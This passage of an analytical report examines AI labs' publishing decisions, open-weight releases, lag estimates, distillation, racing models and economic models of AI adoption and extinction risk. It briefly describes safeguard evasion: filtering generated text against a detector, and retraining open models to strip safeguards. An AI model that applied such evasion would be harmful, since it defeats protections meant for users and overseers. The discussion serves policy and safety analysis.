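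Companies often published their research to help them hire. Many researchers want a reputation outside their company and will accept lower pay to get it. In a 2004 paper, Scott Stern compared job offers to young biologists and found that companies that let scientists publish offered lower pay. Apple had kept its AI research secret for years, but in December 2016, when it was struggling to recruit researchers, it announced that they could publish.

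Free software can also set a standard. A student who learns PyTorch at university can start work at Meta without retraining, and outsiders fix and extend the software at no cost to Meta.

A company may also gain by making a *complement* cheaper, which is something customers use along with the company's product. Suppose a business has $100 to spend on an AI project. If the model costs $40, the business has $60 left for computing power. If an equally good model is free, it can spend all $100 on computing power. Companies that sell chips, such as Nvidia, or rent out computers therefore have a good reason to give away models and software.

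But by the same reasoning, a company that sells the model itself has a reason not to publish. In 2017 a better language model was a research result that might improve Google Translate. After ChatGPT, it was a product with paying customers, and a paper explaining how to make one helped competitors win those customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business that would have gained from cheaper models.

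### The retreat from publishing

OpenAI began limiting what it released before it had much to sell. It published a paper on GPT-2 in February 2019 but released the model in four stages, ending in November. By then, two young researchers from Brown University had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI had withheld the full model's weights but had described the method well enough for others to follow.

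When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. Its technical report gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons. Secrecy serves both purposes, so we can't tell from the decision how much each mattered to OpenAI.

Google later began to restrict its publishing too. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

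The labs have cut back selectively on what they publish. They still publish a good deal about safety tests and how to examine a model's inner workings. They say least about how they make models more capable, which is what rivals would most like to know.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University and its partners, measures openness more broadly, scoring developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 six months later. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

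Part of the fall came from new questions and new companies, since the researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), they also compiled the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, because those six did not submit their own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses do far better. On questions about how they built their models, the four in the index averaged about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A likely reason is that business customers such as banks, unlike people using free chatbots, can insist on answers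 before they sign a contract.

### Open weights as a partial substitute

As papers became less informative, other developers began to give away finished models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models starting in 2023, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai became the main suppliers of open weights.

Companies release open models for different reasons. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, that outsiders would improve an open model, and that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's. Alibaba rents out computers, and a free model increases demand for them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that giving work away earned respect and attracted talented people, the same rewards a university scientist gets from publishing a paper.

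Open weights also help Chinese companies win foreign customers, who can run the models on their own machines instead of sending their data to China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that low prices and open weights make Chinese models easier to adopt. A developer that is behind also has less to lose by giving its model away, because it would sell few subscriptions to the second-best model anyway. The free model also limits what the leader can charge.

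A company can become more or less open when its competitive position changes. Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights, though it planned to release open versions eventually, and Alibaba has kept some of its best recent models closed. But after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu opened a model it had planned to keep closed.

### How far behind open weights are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

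Epoch AI repeated a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as matching a closed one unless the closed model's lead was larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The average gap was four months, up from the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. When the open model had to score strictly higher, the gap was six months.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* puts the difference at about four months, based on nine public tests and eight private ones. A developer can tune a model to do well on public questions, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do so more aggressively. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, measured DeepSeek V4 on nine tests, two of them unpublished. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind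 on cyber*, Barry estimates the gap for cyber skills.

| Estimate | Open model or tests | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open model each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
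| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, nine tests | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private tests | 8–10 months |

All these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model is released to the public. If a lab keeps a model to itself for three months before release, the true gap is three months longer than the measured one. If the leading labs began to delay their releases, open models would appear to catch up without getting any better.

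If a training run takes about three months and followers are four months behind the leaders, training accounts for most of the gap, and secrecy delays followers by only weeks. If the gap is eight months, secrecy could matter more, but the followers' shortage of chips could explain the longer gap just as well.

### Weights without the recipe

With open weights, outsiders can adapt a model and study its inner workings, but they can't repeat the training or find out what data went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. On the transparency index, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed.

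Weights alone mostly help people use and adapt the model they already have, but some developers share more. A Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. DeepSeek published R1's training method along with its weights, so other labs could use the method on their own models. ImageNet and the transformer paper spread the same way, because researchers could examine them and build something different.

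### How knowledge gets out anyway

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023. One joined OpenAI, and others founded AI companies such as Cohere and Character.AI. Nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of the American labs are. Staff at different labs also gossip with each other. Epoch AI points out that people and ideas also move towards the richest labs, so these leaks don't always help the labs that are behind.

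A company can also learn from a rival's model by collecting its answers and training on them, a practice loosely called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. MiniMax may have gathered about 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1 to a smaller model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly the gap in compute spending between the leaders and the followers it studied.

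Secrecy is least effective against the competitors it is aimed at, because they can hire a lab's staff and buy access to its models. University researchers and regulators who used to learn the same things from published papers usually can't do either.

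## Whether openness makes AI safer

Whether the labs have made AI more dangerous by publishing less depends on what they stopped sharing. A developer can share what it learns about making models safe, what it learns about making them more capable, the weights of a finished model, or how advanced its work is. It can share any of these without the others, and each affects safety differently.

### Safety findings

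The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the racing model with Armstrong and Shulman, published an early analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in 2017. He wrote that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Every lab can use a published safety method, and outsiders may notice problems that the developer has missed. Bostrom thought developers could more easily fool themselves about a model's safety than about its abilities, because they get much clearer feedback on what it can do.

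Companies still have reasons to keep some safety findings private. A technique that stops a coding agent from deleting files is worth more to the company that invented it if rivals don't have it. Explaining how a safeguard works may also reveal how the model works, and publishing a paper about a dangerous flaw may expose the company to lawsuits from customers.

Publishing some findings would help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a program that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so they could learn to detect it. When the researchers ran Grover's articles through their detector and kept only those it missed, these were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same. A lab can reduce this problem by publishing the general method and giving the working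 detector only to people it trusts.

Labs may also respond to better safety research by moving faster, as they do in Gan's model. But in that model, the added speed cancels at most about a third of the safety gain, so the case for sharing most safety findings is strong.

### Capability findings

Bostrom expected openness about algorithms and code to speed up AI only modestly. He worried more that it would bring competitors closer together, since only computing power and data would then separate them. Suppose the leading lab is nine months ahead and needs six months to make its new model safe. It can do the work and still release first. If publishing its research has cut its lead to two months, the same work puts it four months behind, perhaps behind a lab that skips it. A safeguard that makes the model slower or weaker creates the same problem. The more labs there are near the front, the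 more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also sees advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to control the most powerful AI, and labs that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to hurry. He is less convinced that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because labs that share code may all build in the same flaw.

Publishing findings long before AI becomes dangerous does little harm, because they would have spread by then anyway. A lab could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. But rivals who expect it to stop have no reason to treat its openness as a promise to share the rewards.

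Gan reached a much more favourable result by assuming that every lab publishes every capability finding at once. In the basic model, three labs keep their findings private as they race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. With complete publication, they all work from one shared frontier and reach the end of the takeoff period together. Each discovery brings every lab's arrival forward equally, so working harder doesn't improve a lab's one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

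Publication also removes the externality. Suppose a lab is considering extra research that would bring its own arrival forward by a month if it kept the results secret. Leaving the contest aside, the lab would gain 0.25% from getting its rewards sooner. The research would also raise the cumulative hazard by a third of V, the value of a month, because the lab creates a third of the hazard. The lab would therefore go ahead whenever V was below 0.75%.

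If the labs pool their findings, the same research brings the shared arrival date forward by only a third of a month. The lab gains about 0.08%, while the research still adds a third of V to the hazard. It now goes ahead only if V is below 0.25%. With N labs and a discount rate of r, the comparison changes from

r against V ÷ N

to

r ÷ N against V ÷ N

N cancels, which leaves V = r, the same stopping point as under a common rule. The lab now bears the full hazard for each month it gains. On average, the labs spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, and the risk falls to 6%. The model determines only this average, so one lab could do most of the research while the others waited for its results.

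Openness can weaken labs' incentives to make discoveries. Economists normally count this as a drawback, but the labs in Gan's model are better off with fewer discoveries because each one brings danger closer. Bostrom had also pointed out that a general rule requiring openness might slow research by making it less profitable. AI's history is a reason not to rely on this effect. Progress was rapid when companies published most freely, partly because publishing helped them recruit researchers and sell other products. The labs in Gan's model don't get these benefits.

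Delay is one of three ways Gan names in which real publication would fall short of the ideal. With Gan's numbers, a lab three months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has about a 39% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, so waiting three months to publish restores part of the contest that ideal publication would remove. Even prompt publication might leave a head start of that size, because rivals would still have to train a model with the new method.

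A lab could also keep its best finding private while reading everyone else's. It would get ahead, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had held anything back. A promise to publish everything therefore has the same weakness as a promise to be careful. Gan does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement.

The third difficulty is that Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. A foreign lab could use everything American labs published and add its own secret discoveries. American labs could try to share findings only with one another, but they would have to stop those findings from leaking abroad, and they already struggle to keep secrets from nearby labs.

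Because of these gaps, partial openness could be more dangerous than either extreme. If labs share enough to catch up with each other but can still win by keeping the last discovery secret, they face the close race that Bostrom feared. Gan's formula also suggests this, since one more month of head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.9 percentage points when two labs are level, but by only about 0.7 points when the lab already has a 90% chance. Gan's result therefore strongly supports a binding agreement to publish everything, if anyone could enforce one, but gives little support for publishing a little more.

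### Model weights

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, make the case for open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's internal numbers, which paid online access does not provide. Open weights also spread power, because small companies and people in poorer countries can adapt a leading model without asking its developer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers closed systems the greater near-term danger because he believes they will soon control much of what people read and watch.

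The first argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. Websites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined attacker will find or keep one. Attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they then do with it. Honest users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, because even training on harmless data can erode them. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

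Shevlane and Dafoe suggest weighing such arguments by asking whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it can spread. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders once the software's maker has had time to prepare, because programmers can often repair the flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers automatically. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. Research on making viruses can be nearly as one-sided, because some viruses have no vaccine.

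The people who gain most from openness are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, this includes groups that could afford to run a model but not to train one. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need so many chips and so much expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That protection may not last long, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly.

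In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged that publishing AI research was more likely to help attackers than publishing software flaws was. Much misuse of AI exploits human habits that can't be patched like software. Criminals have, for example, faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to exploit people's trust in a familiar voice. Today's models also find software flaws, which defenders can repair. Since open models are several months behind closed ones in cyber skills, defenders who use the closed models have some time to find and fix flaws first. That delay would help little against a new biological virus with no treatment. Releasing a model openly can therefore favor defenders for some of its abilities and attackers for others, but a developer has to release all of them together.

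### How much risk one more release adds

Much of the debate over particular releases concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. An example is gpt-oss-120b, one of two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 as its first with open weights since GPT-2. Bengio and colleagues note OpenAI's report that even maliciously retrained versions of the model did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

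On that evidence, OpenAI's release gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. But the best models on the test, some of them open, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Each developer can say that its model adds little to what others have already released, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%.

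Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer should not justify a release by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Instead, it should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This is the better question for a government, which can set a rule for everyone, but a single developer that holds back while others release may achieve very little.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm open weights have added. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the extra risk compared with closed models unclear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. This is only weakly reassuring, because much of the evidence would have to come from watching how people use a model, and developers can't do that once its weights are public.

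Developers can make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious retraining as defences added later. But it may also remove useful knowledge, which could make the model worse at helping vaccine researchers, for example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards of this kind.

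A blanket rule for or against open weights would be a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view, that some models might enable serious misuse if open, while others might hold back science or concentrate power if closed. In doubtful cases there is a good argument for waiting, because a developer can release the weights later but can't take them back. If the model turns out to be safe, waiting will have delayed public use by some months.

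### Information about progress

A lab can also reveal how advanced its work is without explaining how it got there, which could calm a race or make it worse. Emery and colleagues studied this in their draft on information hazards (true information that does harm when it spreads). The published version is about countries developing a dangerous military technology, but the same mathematics can describe companies.

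As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, every precaution costs a competitor some performance, but the better performer doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the chance that competitor i beats competitor j as

e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

where k is performance (ability less safety) and m is how *decisive* the race is. At m = 0, winning is pure luck. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning, and at m = 20 it gives 88%.

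Suppose first that even the smallest lead decides the outcome and both competitors know each other's ability. If the gap in ability is D and their enmity is η (on the earlier scale from 0 to 1), the leader chooses a safety level of D ÷ η, or complete safety if that is more than 1. With η at 0.9, a leader 0.9 ahead takes every precaution, while one 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Learning each other's ability therefore makes competitors safer if they are far apart but reckless if they are close.

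Which effect matters more depends on m. In one example, where abilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, sharing information about ability lowers the average risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without showing them. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These examples show that revealing capabilities could either slow a race or speed it up, but they were chosen to illustrate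 the model and can't test it.

A wide and visible gap can also make a bargain possible. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* describes a similar deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

If a small lead is decisive, information about progress is more likely to intensify the race between the leading AI labs than to ease it, because the labs are close together. Emery and colleagues suggest in a draft that a small lead will be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods than if it depends on unpredictable new ideas. Nobody has measured which is the case. The labs can already test one another's released models, so new disclosures would matter most for models still in development.

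The effect of openness also depends on who receives the information. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities helps society prepare and lets people forecast risks better. A government can't plan for a model it doesn't know exists, but it can plan without rival labs knowing about the model. External evaluators working within a company could tell officials how advanced its models are without telling its competitors.

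The table gives the most likely effects of each kind of openness.

| What a developer shares | Effect on pace | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Small, though labs may speed up a little as the danger falls | Good, except where a finding helps attackers get round safeguards |
| Capability findings | Partial sharing helps followers catch up; complete and immediate sharing could slow every lab | Partial sharing makes it harder for a leader to pause; complete sharing removes the reason to race |
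| Model weights | Faster use and adaptation of existing models, with less effect on the most advanced ones | More outside research and less concentrated power, but no recall and easier misuse; the balance depends on the model |
| How advanced its work is | Slower if rivals learn that they are far apart, faster if they are close and a small lead is decisive | Rivals take more care when far apart and less when close; governments can prepare in either case |

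## Whether markets and open science look far enough ahead

Knowing how advanced AI has become helps only if somebody plans for what comes next. Critics doubt that markets or open science will do so, and their argument has four premises:

1. The people who decide how fast AI develops give little weight to harm that is many years away.
2. The people whom AI may harm have no say in its price.
3. Some harms are permanent by the time anyone learns about them.
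4. Nobody is responsible for the total effect.

If all four are true, companies and researchers will do too little about large, distant and permanent harms, even if each behaves sensibly. Governments would not necessarily do better, since elections make them short-sighted too.

### Distant harm and absent victims

At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 billion of harm in 20 years counts as about $55 billion today. At 15%, which an investor in risky companies might use, it counts as about $6 billion. If a safeguard against that harm costs $20 billion now, it is worth buying only at rates below about 8.4%. A venture fund that has to repay its investors within about ten years has even less reason to consider harm 20 years away.

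Yet markets can look much further ahead than this. In Britain and Singapore, people buy some homes outright and others on leases that run out. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found in 2015 that buyers paid only 10–15% less for a lease of about 100 years than for a similar home owned outright. That implies a discount rate below 3% for benefits more than a century away. Investors demand far higher returns from start-ups largely because most start-ups disappoint, not because investors are impatient.

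Discounting also matters less if the danger is close. Even at an annual discount rate of 15%, $100 billion of harm in five years counts as about $50 billion today. Someone who expects dangerous AI that soon should worry less about investors' discount rates than about whether the harm will cost investors anything.

Home buyers care about the distant future because they or their heirs can sell the home. Nobody has a comparable stake in the harm an AI system does to strangers, and people not yet born can't sue, vote or refuse to buy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, point out that leaving such harm out of companies' decisions affects where AI spreads first as well as how fast. If AI-made disinformation damages democracy but earns money for social media companies, they may adopt AI sooner than society would want. A single tax rate on all uses of AI can't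 correct the order of adoption, because the companies that bear the least of the harm would still go first.

Prices leave out benefits as well as harms. Customers often gain more than they pay, which is why Choi and colleagues recommend a liability rule that makes a developer pay for less than the full harm. People in the future also have no say in whether development is delayed, and some might prefer an early cure for cancer to ten more years of testing.

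### Permanent harm and scattered responsibility

Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Schools might be unable to remove them if they turned out to harm pupils' learning. Older technologies offer some reassurance, because governments eventually banned both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, as the economist Joshua Gans recalls in a Business & Finance column, though the bans couldn't undo earlier lead poisoning.

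A different problem arises when responsibility is spread across many organizations. Choi and colleagues describe banks and hospitals that all rely on the same few AI systems, so one fault disrupts them all at once. Each bank may have chosen the most reliable system available, and no bank has reason to ask how many others chose it. Rival labs that share a hazard are in a similar position.

Open science can support research that takes many years to produce a discovery. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in 2004, when few researchers believed in them, and his Toronto team won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Open science is less good at anticipating harm. Scientists earn credit for a new method whether or not anyone has studied its effects, and they can't take the method back after publishing it.

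### The case for trial and error

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* is the classic argument against central planning. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and is spread across millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. No planning office could collect all that knowledge in time. Similarly, a nurse may notice within a week that an AI system misreads certain patients' notes, a problem a regulator might never have thought to test for.

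In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices fail when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and that some regulation has to take their place. His argument for relying on prices is therefore stronger against planning what AI is for than against limiting the damage it does to others.

Michael Polanyi made a similar argument for science in 1962. He compared scientists to people working on one huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of each other. Each looks for the next piece that fits, and they finish sooner than if a director told everyone what to do.

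The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended this reasoning to danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that forbids any trial until it is proved safe also loses what it would have learned from small errors. He thought a society does better to get good at recovering from surprises, because it can't predict most of them. Even experts predict badly. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. Following that advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists.

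People often cite Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against planning technology. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year programme, which cost about $400 million, to build computers that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. AI later advanced mainly through neural networks instead. The United States and Britain also started large programmes in response, partly because they feared falling behind Japan.

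Other public programmes have succeeded. The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years early, but its planners knew what they wanted and roughly how to get it. The Fifth Generation planners had to guess which design would win. A safety regulator doesn't have to make that guess, so the Fifth Generation project's failure is weak evidence about whether governments can set sensible tests or limits.

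*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent defence of the view that society will adjust to AI gradually. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because hospitals, courts and companies change slowly however fast the models improve. That would give people time to find and fix faults. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to strengthen society's defences rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile.

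A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But user counts don't measure how much of an organisation's work has changed.

A more serious difficulty is that some dangers don't depend on slow organisations adopting AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, and a lab can use one for AI research before anyone outside the lab has seen it. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines AI far surpassing people within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that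 strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how soon to expect it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily steer a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. They find out only after companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology, when changing it is slow and expensive.

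The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add rules for them during negotiations, and the act came into force 40 months after the proposal.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that are easy to correct, rather than to wait or to ban whatever they don't understand. For example, a school can drop a chatbot next term if it has only tried it in two classes, but not if it has redesigned every exam around it.

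### How fast a wise planner would go

Economists have tried to work out how quickly a planner who cared about everyone would let AI spread. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to AI, which improves faster. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that AI will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has about a 5% chance of arriving each year. Half of the sectors using AI when the disaster strikes can't switch back, and they suffer permanent damage.

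The planner learns simply by waiting. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output from AI this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate (5%), η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%), and the lasting loss is what being stuck with AI would cost in today's money, at a 4% discount rate. The table applies this formula to three sectors. It shows the year in which each should switch if no disaster has happened, assuming that the old technology improves by 2% a year.

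| Yearly damage after a disaster, compared with the sector's output from AI | AI improves by 2.6% a year | AI improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to output | year 18 | year 9 |
| Three times output | year 35 | year 48 |
| Five times output | year 43 | year 59 |

Faster progress brings forward the switch in the least dangerous sector but delays it in the other two. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so waiting a few years loses only a small share of them.

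These long waits depend partly on the assumption that AI starts out no better than the old technology. If AI were already much better, the planner would switch sooner. Another assumption in the model is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses AI.

Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that last assumption. His model has two periods, and the planner can discover harm only through people's use of AI in the first. The more people use it, the more likely the planner is to discover the harm.

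Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 in each period, the harm is 4 if AI turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. The table, calculated from Gans's payoff formulas, shows what share of possible AI use the planner should allow in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Use reveals harm, and the planner can withdraw AI | Use reveals harm, but nobody can withdraw AI |
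|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | all | about 69% |
| 26% | none | all | about 47% |
| 30% | none | all | none |

If the planner can withdraw AI, full use is worth trying at up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if the planner learns nothing from using it. This gives trial and error only limited support, because in the two-period model learning can never double the chance of harm that a planner should accept. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit, learning would raise that limit only from 0.1% to 0.19%.

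The case for a pause therefore depends on what researchers can learn during it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain summary of Gans's article, concludes that without such learning only someone "really worried" should want a pause. Laboratory tests can reveal some faults without wide use, but Gans doubts they can show how millions of people will change their behaviour. He also suggests funding research on several AI designs, so that there is an alternative if the main one proves harmful.

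### Testing on some of the public

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a middle course, in which a developer first releases an AI system to a limited number of people. Suppose finding out whether the system is safe is worth $1 billion, and each user in the trial adds $1,000 of expected harm. A trial with a million users is certain to give an answer, but it also causes $1 billion of expected harm, which cancels the gain. In one version of their formula, the best size is 250,000 users, which gives a 50% chance of an answer, so the trial is worth $500 million and causes $250 million of expected harm.

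Such a trial is worthwhile only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If release is permanent, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule is to allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why making developers pay for harm may not be enough. Suppose a release would earn $500 million, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the system should stay off the market. But if the developer believes the chance is 1%, it expects to pay only $100 million and releases the system. Charging optimistic developers more in advance wouldn't work, because every developer would then claim to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the trial itself and then approve or forbid wider release.

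That solution depends on the regulator having the better estimate, which Hayek would have questioned. Still, more than 50 financial regulators have used the same approach since Britain introduced it in 2015, letting companies test products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial of the same kind.

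### Growth against extinction

For the worst risk, human extinction, nobody could learn from the error. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk is worth taking for faster growth. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In Jones's simplest model, people should continue as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

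The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 for an average American today, and it increases as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

How long people should use AI depends on how much they gain from extra income. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start.

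Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than higher incomes do. In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and each doubling of income is again worth half as much as the last. AI that brings 10% growth is worth a risk of up to 4.9% in this model. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because people would be risking their lives to live much longer.

Jones treats this as a choice between using AI now and never using it, though he accepts that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden adds growth from other sources to Jones's model and finds a weaker case for taking large risks.

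Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product to limit Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

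Jones ran the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and people not yet born counted for nothing. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is right when

ξ × T × W < 1

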